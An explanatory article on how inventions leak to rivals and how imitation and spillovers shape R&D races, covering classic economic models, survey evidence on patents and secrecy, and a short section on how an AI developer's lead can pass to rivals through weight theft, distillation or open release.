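# Appropriability, spillovers and imitation in economic models of technology races

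## What does it mean for the gains from an invention to leak?

Appropriability, in the economics of innovation, is the share of an invention's gains that its inventor can keep. The rest goes elsewhere: to customers, who often pay less than the invention is worth to them, and to rivals, who learn from it or copy it. The subject matters to economists because it bears on whether anyone will pay for research in the first place. Bessen and Maskin, in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, give the standard argument, which is that a patent shields inventors from imitators and so gives them a reason to bear the cost of inventing. (They go on to dispute it for industries, software among them, where each invention builds on the one before.)

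In a technology race, two or more companies or states work toward the same invention, and part of what leaks from the winner goes to its rivals. Leakage therefore changes both the reward for coming first and the penalty for coming second.

A new drug has high appropriability because the company that finds it can patent the molecule. For the life of the patent, generally twenty years from filing, nobody else may sell the drug without permission. A new sauce has low appropriability because the cook who invents it has almost no such protection. Another cook can taste the dish, guess at the ingredients and serve a passable version a week later. A cook who bottles the sauce and keeps the method secret may keep much more of the gains.

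The second cook's version is an imitation, a copy of a finished invention made at some cost and after some delay. The week is the first cook's lead time, the period between the first party's success and its rivals' catching up. Spillover is a broader term for any knowledge from one party's research that helps others who did not pay for it. When the drug company publishes a trial showing that its molecule lowers blood pressure by blocking a certain protein, chemists at other companies learn which protein to target, even though they aren't allowed to copy the molecule. A failed trial also helps them, since they can drop that line of work. So a drug can be very hard to imitate and still produce large spillovers.

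In *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, David Teece used the phrase "regime of appropriability" for the conditions, apart from firm and market structure, that govern how much profit an innovator can capture. He put two of these first, the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* divides the technological part into how far people can write the knowledge down, how complex it is, and how easily a rival can take the product apart and work out how it was made. Its cautionary case is EMI, the British company behind the CAT scanner. The scanner was a remarkable advance in medical technology, but EMI had no good plan for profiting from it.

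Inventors can rely on secrecy instead of patents, but it is hard to keep an invention secret while using it. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, start from the observation that inventors commonly have to disclose part of an invention to exploit it, whether to get a patent or to persuade partners to invest, and that any disclosure makes copying easier. In their model, inventors with small advances face no imitation, while those with large advances rely mainly on secrecy.

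### What leaks, and in which direction

Knowledge can leak while research is still going on, which changes how soon someone succeeds. Rivals can also copy the finished product, which changes what success is worth and therefore how hard firms try. Jennifer Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) isolates the effect of copying with an extreme assumption. Each firm's research findings stay private until one firm succeeds, and then every other firm can imitate the invention immediately and for free. *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers*, by Chi Man Leung and Kwok, models leaks during research. When a second firm enters the race, the first firm's chance of success changes because knowledge now flows between their research efforts.

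In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and within about a year learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked. A rival who knows how a product works must still build it, so a firm's lead time can be much longer than these figures.

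Spillovers also differ in direction. Some run both ways. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, pointed out that engineers often cannot find the specialised know-how they need in any publication, and that the people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms. They therefore have a strong reason to ask one another. Other spillovers run only from the firm that does more research to the firm that does less. Amir and Wooders (1997), in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures*, studied two firms that start out identical and found that they never settle on the same amount of research, so one becomes the innovator and the other the imitator. The direction of spillovers also affects the case for cooperation. *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999) found that a joint laboratory always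 leaves consumers better off, but raises the firms' profits only under stricter assumptions than those that suffice when knowledge flows in several directions.

### What the winner and the loser receive

Race models reduce all of this to two numbers. The payoff to the winner, the party that succeeds first, is L, for "leader", and the payoff to the loser is F, for "follower". Both are totals over the whole future. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Ulrich Doraszelski (2008) counts in L all the revenue the winner expects from the invention, less its costs, and in F all the cash the loser expects, less the cost of imitating. Both payoffs depend on the length and breadth of the patent and on the intensity of competition once the product is on sale.

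Leakage usually lowers L and raises F, though not necessarily by the same amount. If two sellers of the same drug cut their prices to compete, patients gain much of what the winner loses. F can even exceed what the loser had before the race. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, noted that a firm may benefit from its rival's discovery when the rival can license the innovation or the firm can imitate it. Standard results about research races need not hold when the loser benefits in this way.

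The effect of L and F on effort depends on what would happen if a firm did not invest. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it did not. In a race, the second amount depends on whether nobody makes the invention, leaving the market as it was, or a rival makes it.

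Suppose that two drug companies each own a business worth 20 (in tens of millions of dollars, say) until somebody finds a better drug. The figures below are invented. A company's gain depends on which alternative it compares the outcome with.

| Protection of the new drug | L | F | Gain compared with no invention (L − 20) | Gain compared with losing (L − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtight patent | 100 | 5 | 80 | 95 |
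| Rival copies after a delay | 80 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Rival copies at once, for free | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

If a patent fully prevents copying, the loser ends up worse off than before, because the new drug takes most of its old business. Fear of losing is then the stronger motive, and a company may move earlier than it would without a rival, to stop the other from being first. Economists call this preemption. If copying is free and instant, each company would still like the drug to exist, but neither gains anything by being the one to find it. Each would rather the other paid for the research, so the contest becomes a waiting game.

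The pattern does not depend on these figures. Leakage reduces the gain from winning both by lowering L and by raising F, but it reduces the gain over no invention only by lowering L.

Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, call the two motives the profit incentive and the competitive threat, and argue that the outcome of technological competition between firms "(or countries)" depends on their relative strength. Doraszelski explains them using a firm's reaction function, which gives its best level of effort for each level its rival might choose. The profit incentive is the effort the firm would make if its rival did no research, and the competitive threat is the effort it would make if its rival were researching so intensely that it was about to succeed.

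### Chance, time and mutual guessing

Firms in a race don't know when they will succeed, so the models treat success as a matter of chance. The success rate is the chance per period that a research effort succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. Reinganum and Doraszelski both use a version in which past effort does not make future success more likely, just as earlier throws of a die do not make a six more likely on the next one. This is a strong simplification, since real laboratories accumulate knowledge, but it keeps the arithmetic manageable. In one of Doraszelski's examples, two firms each choose an effort that gives them a success rate of about one in six per year. Their combined rate is one in three, so the race lasts three years on average.

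The leak rate is the chance per period that the leader's technology reaches a rival after the race has been won. If the rate is one in ten per month, the lead lasts ten months on average, though it could end in the first month.

Discounting means counting a later gain as worth less than the same gain today, as one would with money that could earn interest in the meantime. At the 5% annual interest rate in Doraszelski's example, a prize of 100 at the end of that three-year race is worth about 87 at the start. Someone who discounts heavily cares little about gains that arrive much later and relatively more about the immediate gains from a short lead.

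A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that none could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The concept matters for leakage because a change in L or F affects both parties at once. A firm that learns its rival will be able to copy it has to reconsider its own effort and allow for the rival doing the same. The result can differ from what either would have done alone.

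### How an AI lead passes to rivals

An AI developer's finished product is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computer chips can run the model. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, costs a great deal to produce and almost nothing to duplicate, so the file is more like the recipe for a drug than the drug itself. One developer's success can help its rivals catch up in four ways.

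The most direct way for the gains to leak is theft of the model's weights. The thief gets a model as good as the original, but not the knowledge that went into making it. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a thief who wanted to learn how the developer made the model would have to try further attacks on it, such as model inversion, which tries to recover information about a model's training from the model itself. He also says a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, though he would not be surprised if there were many chances.

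Distillation is ordinary imitation, with a cost and a delay. A rival asks the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no break-in, and access as a paying customer may be enough. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill considers a future in which each model helps to train the next. A developer might use one model to build a second and the second to build a third, at great expense. A fast follower could then use the third to train a fourth, and take the lead without having paid for the first three. Whitfill wonders whether developers could prevent this by legal or technical means, but expects they would more likely keep their best models for internal use.

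In an open release, the developer chooses to publish a model's weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares such a model to open-source software, which anyone may download for free, and observes that the model can truly belong to its user but that nobody can control who gets it. The lead time on that model falls to almost nothing, though the developer may still keep its training methods secret.

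Independent rediscovery means that a rival reaches the same ability through its own research. This can happen without any leak, although published papers, staff who change employers and the knowledge that the ability is possible all help the rival get there sooner. Security therefore can't preserve a lead forever, even if a developer guards its weights perfectly.

### The dispute over expected leakage

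If everyone in an AI race expects the leader's model to reach its rivals before long, does that slow the race or reward the party that rushes? This is hard to answer partly because "the race" covers several decisions: how much to spend on getting ahead, how fast to use a lead, and how long to test a model before release.

One view is that expected leakage slows a race. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* considers states competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model weights, winning is worth less because the lead will be short, and losing is less bad because the loser will soon have the same model. Better security would reverse both effects and strengthen the reason to race. The post presents this only as a plausible effect and does not claim that better security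 is harmful on balance. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that nobody has much reason to invest in a model that anyone can steal, but that if theft is impossible, whoever gets there first could dominate everybody else, so the incentive to race is huge.

The argument for the opposite answer starts with a developer that is already ahead. If this leader expects a rival to steal its model within a few months, it has only those months to profit from the model, put it to military use or use it to build a successor, and every week of testing uses up some of that time. The theft also brings the rival close enough to hope to overtake, which gives both sides reason to hurry. On this account, secure weights give a leader time to be careful.

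## Do firms invest less when their inventions are easily copied?

The view that expected leakage slows an AI race extends an older claim that ordinary companies spend too little on research when others can take the results. The American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow gave this claim its modern form. Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) considered the research furthest from any product. A company that pays for such research can't tell in advance what it will be good for, and many of the uses will turn up in businesses the company isn't in. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) widened the argument to invention in general. Research is risky, inventors can keep only part of the gains, and knowledge costs nothing extra to use a second time. Charging for knowledge therefore shuts out people who could have used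 it at no cost to anyone, but an inventor who doesn't charge earns nothing. Even selling an idea is awkward, since a buyer can't judge it until he has heard it, and by then he has it without paying.

An example with invented figures shows how an inventor's decision to invest depends on its lead, the time before rivals copy its product. Research costs 50 and leads to a product that benefits people by 20 a year, forever. While the inventor is the only seller, it collects 10 of those 20. Once rivals copy the product, competition lowers the price and the inventor collects nothing. At 5% interest, the benefits are worth 400 today. The inventor's share is worth only 18.6 if the lead lasts two years, so it does not invest, but 77.2 if the lead lasts ten years, so it does. The lead has to last at least six years for the research to pay.

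The shorter lead stops only research that needs the longer lead to be profitable. Research costing 15 would be profitable with either lead and research costing 100 with neither. How much leakage matters therefore depends on how many projects fall in between, which theory alone can't determine.

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. It put their initial share at around 7% and estimated that the extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year. If inventors kept 2.2% of the gains from every project, a project's value to society would have to be about 45 times its cost for the inventor to break even. But 2.2% is an average, and companies presumably choose projects where they expect to keep more. American companies also did a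 great deal of research in those decades, even though the average share was low.

### Two firms that learn from each other

The lone inventor in the example has no rival whose research might help it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) introduced the standard model of two firms that learn from each other.

Both firms sell the same product, and each unit initially costs A to make. In the first stage, each firm chooses how far to lower its own unit cost through research. A reduction of x costs the firm γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. The same research also lowers the rival's unit cost by βx, for free. The spillover share β runs from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where the rival's unit cost falls by as much as the firm's own. In the second stage, each firm decides how much to produce. The price, a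 − bQ, falls as the two firms' total output Q rises.

To solve the model, one starts from the second stage. Given the research already done, firm 1 produces

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The term (2 − β) is the firm's benefit from its own research. It falls from 2 to 1 as β rises from 0 to 1, because the same research also lowers the rival's costs and makes it a tougher competitor. The term (2β − 1) is the effect of the rival's research on the firm. It is negative when β is below one half, because the rival's lower costs hurt the firm more than the spillover helps it, and positive when β is above one half.

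Each firm anticipates this when it chooses its research. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

The table gives the results for a = 100, A = 60, b = 1 and γ = 4. The last column shows what happens if the firms choose their research together, to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers.

| Spillover share β | Research per firm (x) | Research spending per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Research per firm if chosen jointly |
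|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 39.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Each firm invests steadily less in research as more of it leaks to the other. With complete spillovers (β = 1), each does exactly half as much research as with none (β = 0) and spends a quarter as much on it, whatever the values of the other parameters. But unit costs fall by the same amount in both cases, because with complete spillovers each firm gets the full benefit of both research programmes. Unit costs fall furthest when β is one half. Each firm's profit is higher with complete spillovers than with none (212.5, against 175), because it gets the same cost reduction for much less money.

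This is consistent with Nelson and Arrow's argument that firms do less research than would be worth doing. In the same example, the amount of research that would be best for customers and firms together rises from 5.7 per firm with no spillovers to 20 with complete spillovers, because each piece of research then benefits both firms. The firms do seven-eighths of that amount with no spillovers and one-eighth with complete spillovers.

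Firms that plan their research jointly do more of it as copying gets easier. A firm that chooses alone ignores how its research affects its rival. That effect is harmful when β, the share of a firm's cost reduction that its rival also gets, is below one half, and helpful when β is above one half. Partners take the effect into account, so they do less research than they would separately in the first case and more in the second. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin took this as support for American and European competition rules that let rivals do research together.

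*Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum* (1990) suggests that β, the spillover rate, may depend on the type of research and the product. Generic research should leak more than specific, applied development, and leaked knowledge should be easier to use when the product is standardised. Partners in a joint laboratory can choose to share everything, which amounts to setting β at 1.

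The two economists called their own analysis "very partial". In their model, research always succeeds, with results in proportion to the money spent, and neither firm can be first. Races for a single prize, where the loser may get nothing, need a different model.

### How firms protect their inventions

The models assume a value for the spillover share or the length of the lead, so they can't show whether real firms face serious leakage. The largest early source of evidence is a survey run from Yale University in the 1980s, reported in Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The survey asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to describe what was typical in their industry rather than at their own company, which made them readier to answer. The managers rated ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all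 effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of protecting an invention | New products | New production processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Managers generally rated patents well below being first. Among the eighteen industries with ten or more answers, the drug industry was the only one where a majority considered patents on products strictly more effective than every other method. Levin and colleagues think this is because it is easy to check whether two molecules are the same, but much harder to decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. In other industries, the main weakness of patents was that rivals could legally "invent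 around" them.

Secrecy protects production processes better than products, because a company can keep a process inside the factory, while rivals can buy its products and take them apart.

Although patents did poorly, most industries had some effective way to protect their inventions. Only 11 of the 130 industries rated no method of protecting products above 5, while 34 rated no method of protecting processes above 5. Among the 11, those with more than two responses were all in food and metalworking, such as milk, meat, foundries, and nuts and bolts. Industries where inventors can keep hardly any of the gains from their inventions therefore seem to be a minority, and not the ones people usually have in mind when they talk about a technology race.

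These ratings are opinions, and two managers rating the same industry could use the scale differently. The sample also left out companies that weren't publicly traded. Levin and colleagues point out that patents may matter more to small start-ups, which can't easily build a sales force and may have little else to sell.

A second survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, asked firms what percentage of their innovations each method had protected effectively. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2000) reported averages for new products of about 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. Secrecy, which had come last for products in the Yale survey, now ranked close to the top. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the change may not be entirely real, but both indicate that patents are not the main way most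 manufacturers protect their inventions.

### What it costs to copy, and how long it takes

The Yale managers also estimated how much a rival would have to spend to duplicate an invention well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a major new product without a patent, the estimate was 51% to 75% of the inventor's own research cost in 58 of 127 industries, and 76% to 100% in another 40. Managers in 89 of 129 industries expected the copying to take one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented product, the most common estimates were 26% to 50% of the original cost and six months to a year. For a major product with a patent, managers in 30 industries thought copying would cost more than the original research, and managers in 12 thought nobody could do it in time to matter.

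Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981) had reached similar results in *Imitation Costs and Patents* by studying 48 products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of copying by amounts that depended heavily on the industry. Levin and colleagues report that the increase in that study was 30 percentage points in drugs, 20 in chemicals and only 7 in electronics, compared with 40, 25 to 30 and 7 to 15 points in their own.

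Mansfield estimated that other firms take about a year to learn how a new product works. They usually take longer to have a copy to sell, and longer still to use the knowledge in their own research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracks citations and finds that the most frequent lag between firms is 3.3 years for scientific work and 4.8 years for technology.

Levin and colleagues found almost no relation between how quickly or cheaply rivals could copy in an industry and how much its managers valued lead time. This did not surprise them, because even when copying is quick, the first seller may already have customers and lower costs by the time a copy arrives. An invention can therefore be easy to copy and still profitable, which makes ease of copying an imperfect guide to appropriability.

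### Does better protection lead to more research?

If easy copying discourages investment, industries that protect their inventions better should spend more on research. Richard Levin, Wesley Cohen and David Mowery tested this by combining the Yale survey answers with government data on research spending, and Levin and colleagues summarise the results. Industries where the best available form of protection was more effective introduced new products and processes faster, but did not clearly spend more on research. The suggested explanation is that research budgets pay for both inventing and copying, and better protection may discourage copying more than it encourages inventing. If so, total research spending is a poor measure of how easy copying affects invention, because it includes money spent on reproducing rivals' products.

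Cohen and Walsh (2000), in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, used the Carnegie Mellon data to try to separate two effects of leakage. Knowledge that flows between rivals makes inventions less profitable, which should reduce research, but it also gives firms ideas and makes their own research more productive, which should increase it. They measured these flows by the share of managers who said that information from rivals had suggested new research projects, and estimated all the relationships jointly across 54 industries. Industries that could better protect their inventions spent more on research relative to sales. So did industries with greater flows between rivals, once the model accounted for the harm those flows do to profits. Effective secrecy reduced the flows.

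This supports Nelson and Arrow on incentives but suggests that leakage also has a benefit their argument leaves out. The evidence is only a comparison of industries at one point in time, and semiconductor makers and food processors differ in many ways besides protection. Cohen and Walsh also described parts of the model as "necessarily exploratory" because there was little theory to build on.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, 2013) separated the good and bad effects of other firms' research in another way. Firms that use similar technology may not compete, as with a maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines, and firms that compete for the same customers may use quite different technology. The study used patents to measure how close American companies were in technology, and sales to measure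 how close they were in the market. Research by companies with similar technology made a firm more productive, while research by its market rivals reduced its value by taking away business. The first effect was much larger. The estimated return on an extra dollar of research was 55% for society as a whole and 21% for the company that spent it. Arrow's argument predicts such a gap, although the gap does not show directly how much more the company would spend if it received the full return.

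Changes in the law come closer to an experiment. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law against taking business secrets, in different years, so researchers can compare companies in states that had adopted it with companies in states that had not yet. I. P. L. Png's *Law and Innovation* (2017) found that stronger protection was associated with higher research spending among larger companies and those in high-technology industries.

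But not every form of stronger protection helps. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) studied a doctrine, adopted by some state courts, that lets an employer stop a departing worker from taking a job where he would "inevitably" reveal its secrets. Inventors in those states then produced less innovation, judging by their patents. Companies may have switched from patents to secrecy, which would make the fall look bigger than it was. The economists favor the explanation that inventors had less reason to impress other employers once they could no longer easily move to them. So a law that protects secrets by restricting job moves can weaken researchers' incentives, even if it strengthens the company's.

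These tests support a weaker form of the rule. Protection generally raises the reward for inventing, and there is some evidence that firms respond, but the size of the response varies a lot and can be missed by looking only at research spending.

### Firms that do research in order to copy

One objection to the rule is that firms usually have to do research to benefit from spillovers. In the two-firm model, a firm that did no research would still receive the share β of its rival's cost reduction. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms rarely learn this way. A company needs scientists who understand the subject to recognise a useful result and apply it, and it gets them by doing its own research. Economists call this ability to recognise and apply outside results absorptive capacity.

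If a firm must do research to learn from others, leakage has two opposite effects on its research budget. It makes the firm's own inventions less valuable and the ability to learn more valuable. Suppose a rival's research produces knowledge worth 10, and a firm can use 40% of what leaks with a small laboratory and 80% with a large one. The larger laboratory is worth an extra 2 in learning alone if half the knowledge leaks, and an extra 4 if all of it does. Whether the firm spends more in total depends on how much it loses on its own inventions. Cohen and Levinthal expected the learning effect to be stronger when outside knowledge was hard to absorb.

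The Yale survey fits this account. Managers rated independent research the best way to learn about a competitor's new technology, at 5.00 out of 7 for products and 4.76 for processes, ahead of taking the rival's product apart, buying a licence and hiring the rival's staff. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a company's research in areas where it wasn't copying. Cohen and Walsh's finding that research spending rises with the flow of information from rivals is consistent with this account too.

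Even stolen research seems to be most useful to those who already know the field. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which ran informants in West German industry. They compared the flow of information on each industry between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity gap between the two countries. Industries that received more stolen information narrowed the gap. Without the espionage, they estimate, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. The gains came mainly from a few high-quality pieces of information, and they were larger in industries where East Germany was already closer to the West. Absorptive capacity would predict this, though the same industries might also have had better equipment for using the information. The study measures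 East Germany's gains and does not show whether West German companies did less research because of the spying.

The objection applies most strongly when a rival has to understand the leaked knowledge, such as a research result or the design of a complicated machine. It applies much less to a finished object that works as soon as someone has it, which is one reason stolen AI model weights may not have the same effect as a leaked scientific paper. The objection also concerns how much rivals spend on research, and some of that extra spending goes into copying, so an industry whose firms study one another can spend heavily on research and still produce few first inventions.

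### Inventions that build on one another

James Bessen and Eric Maskin's objection, published in full in 2009, goes further by implying that an inventor may be better off if rivals copy its invention. The argument requires innovation to be sequential, meaning that each invention builds on the last, and complementary, meaning that different firms try different approaches, so two firms searching are more likely to succeed than one.

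In another invented example, two firms can each look for the next improvement to a product, at a cost of 5 per attempt and with a 50% chance of success. If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If neither succeeds, progress stops for good. An improvement is worth 100 to a firm that has the market to itself. If rivals copy every improvement, each firm earns 40 from it, whoever made it, and customers gain the other 20.

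When there is only one improvement to find, a firm does better under strong protection, which is the usual argument for patents. A firm working alone expects 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If both firms search and share the result, each expects 0.75 × 40 − 5 = 25.

Now suppose that each success makes another attempt possible. A firm working alone expects to make one improvement before progress stops, and its total expected profit is 90. If both firms search and copy each other, they expect three improvements between them, and each firm's expected profit is 100. Neither would gain by leaving the research to the other, because progress would then stop sooner. Copying reduces the inventor's profit on each improvement by more than half, but it gives the inventor more improvements to profit from and also makes customers better off.

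The result depends on how much profit firms keep after competing. If each firm kept 30 from an improvement instead of 40, its expected profit with copying would be 70 and it would prefer to work alone. The break-even point is about 37.

Licensing an invention to a rival for a fee would let the inventor keep its protection and still benefit from the rival's research. But Bessen and Maskin argue that the inventor often doesn't know enough about the rival's costs and prospects to set a price the rival will accept. Levin and colleagues had made a similar point about the difficulty of selling rights to information. They wrote that strong protection of one key invention may keep competitors from making improvements that would benefit everyone. In the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, progress was rapid and firms built constantly on one another's work, which they thought strong intellectual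 property might have made impossible. This is a plausible reading of the industry's history, but there is no comparable industry with stronger patents to test it against.

The two conditions are least likely to hold for products like new drugs, where the molecule is often close to the finished product and almost all the cost of finding it comes before the first sale. Nelson and Arrow's simple argument works best for these products, and the Yale managers also valued patents most for them. In software and electronics, where this year's product is the starting point for next year's, copying does less harm to research and may even increase it, but only while a firm that gets copied still earns enough to pay for its next attempt.

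## How does a race change when the loser shares the gains?

Race models replace the steady cost reductions in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model with a single invention. Chance determines which firm finds it, and in the simplest version that firm gets all the gains.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) gave the winner-take-all race its standard form. Each of several identical firms pays a sum at the start that sets its success rate for the rest of the race. The first firm to succeed gets a prize of known value and the others get nothing. Loury found that each firm spends more than it would if the firms set their spending together to maximise their combined profit.

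A firm's extra effort has two effects. It brings the invention forward, which is a real gain, and it makes that firm more likely to win, which is a gain only at its rivals' expense. Suppose two firms work equally hard toward a prize of 100. If one of them doubles its success rate, its chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds, which is worth about 17 to it and costs its rival about 17. Together they gain only from having the invention sooner. Each firm counts the 17 as a benefit and ignores its rival's loss, so both work too hard.

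Loury also found that too many firms may join the race. If a laboratory must reach a certain size to be efficient, firms keep entering until none expects a profit, by which point there are more than would be best. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level best for society, and that firms may research too fast while taking too little risk.

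Firms in Loury's model pay for all their research in advance. Lee and Wilde (1980) had them pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, which reversed one of Loury's results. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as more rivals join, although the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more. Reinganum explains that an extra rival makes a firm less likely to win in both models, but lowers its expected costs only in Lee and Wilde's, where the firm expects to stop paying sooner.

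Tom Lee compared the two models in his doctoral thesis, *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development* (1978), and found that in both, rivals invest more than a single owner of the same projects would, whichever way they pay. He also warned that their shared "winner gets all" assumption was clearly unrealistic.

### Reinganum's race with free copying

In Reinganum's 1982 model, the losers of a race can share the gains. Two or more identical firms look for the same invention until a fixed deadline. At every moment each firm chooses how fast to gather knowledge, u, at a cost of u²/2, and its success rate is proportional to u. The first firm to succeed receives L. The others copy the invention at once for free and receive F, which is no larger than L. If no firm succeeds by the deadline, none receives anything.

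Success brings a firm L but also ends the race, so the firm gives up V, the expected value of continuing. Success therefore adds L − V. The firm increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the value of the extra chance of gaining L − V.

The value of staying in the race, V, includes the chance that a rival succeeds and the firm collects the loser's payoff, F. A higher F therefore makes success less urgent, and Reinganum proved that it slows every firm's research at every date before the deadline. At the deadline, F has no effect because no time is left for a rival to succeed later, so V is zero and only the winner's payoff, L, matters. A higher L speeds up research at every date. Perfect protection combines the highest L with an F of zero, so it produces faster research than any weaker protection.

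Her formula becomes short if there are two firms, no discounting, and a success rate equal to u. With s years left before the deadline, each firm's effort is

u = 2L(L − F) / [3L − (L + 2F)e^(−(L − F)s)]

The table gives each firm's effort when L is 1. The last column uses 2/(2 + 3s), the limit of the formula as F approaches L.

| Years left | F = 0 | F = 0.5 | F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
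| 5 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median time until somebody succeeds rises from about half a year when the loser gets nothing to more than four years when the loser gets as much as the winner.

The last column never reaches zero, even though the winner is no better off than the loser. If research were certain to succeed, there would be no stable outcome when L and F are equal, because each firm would rather copy than invent. But because success is uncertain, a firm that waits may find that its rival hasn't succeeded by the deadline, leaving both with nothing. Reinganum concluded that a firm that wants any payoff does best to pursue it.

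This also depends on the assumed research cost of u²/2, which makes the first bit of research cost almost nothing, so it is always worth doing some. A firm that had to pay a large sum just to open a laboratory might prefer to leave the research to its rival.

### Two rivals sharing a fixed prize

In Reinganum's result, F rises while L stays the same, so the total gain rises. But with leakage, the loser's gain often comes out of the winner's share. An example can isolate this effect by fixing the total, L + F, at 1 and changing only the split.

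Two rivals each choose a success rate x, at a cost of x²/2 a year, and there is no deadline. The discount rate r is 10% a year. The value V of being in the race has to satisfy

rV = x(L − V) + y(F − V) − x²/2

where y is the rival's success rate. The left side is the interest a firm would earn if it could sell its place in the race for V. The right side is what it expects from staying in, namely its chance of winning times the gain from winning, plus the chance of losing times the change that losing brings, minus the cost of research. Both sides must be equal, or the place would be worth more or less than V.

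The firm's best choice is x = L − V, as in Reinganum's model. Since the firms are identical, both choose the same x. Putting y = x and V = L − x into the equation gives

3x²/2 − (L − F − r)x − rL = 0, so x = [(L − F − r) + √((L − F − r)² + 6Lr)]/3

If the two firms chose x together to maximise their combined profit, they would care about the total and not about who won. The same steps then give

x² + rx − r(L + F) = 0, so x = [−r + √(r² + 4(L + F)r)]/2

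With these figures, the joint best is 0.27 no matter how the firms divide the prize. The table shows what the firms do when each chooses for itself.

| Loser's payoff F | Winner's payoff L | Success rate of each firm | Average wait for the invention (years) | Value of the race to each firm, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.328 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.349 |
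| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 0.362 |
| 0.365 | 0.635 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.365 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.348 |

The top row, with x = 0.696 and V = 0.304, satisfies the equation for V. The gain from winning adds 0.484, the loss from losing subtracts 0.212 and the cost of research subtracts 0.242. The total is 0.030, which is 10% of V, as the equation requires.

When the winner takes everything, the firms work more than two and a half times as hard as would be best for them together. This makes the invention arrive more than a year sooner on average, which raises the prize's expected discounted value from 0.84 to 0.93. But it also raises the firms' combined research costs from 0.11 to 0.32, so together they are worse off by about 0.12.

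As the loser's share grows, this excess shrinks. When the loser gets about 36%, each firm's effort matches the joint best. Above that share, the firms put in too little effort. With an equal split, the invention takes 3.3 years on average, against 1.9 at the joint best, and each firm would be better off if both worked harder. Some leakage therefore makes both firms better off, but too much delays the invention too long.

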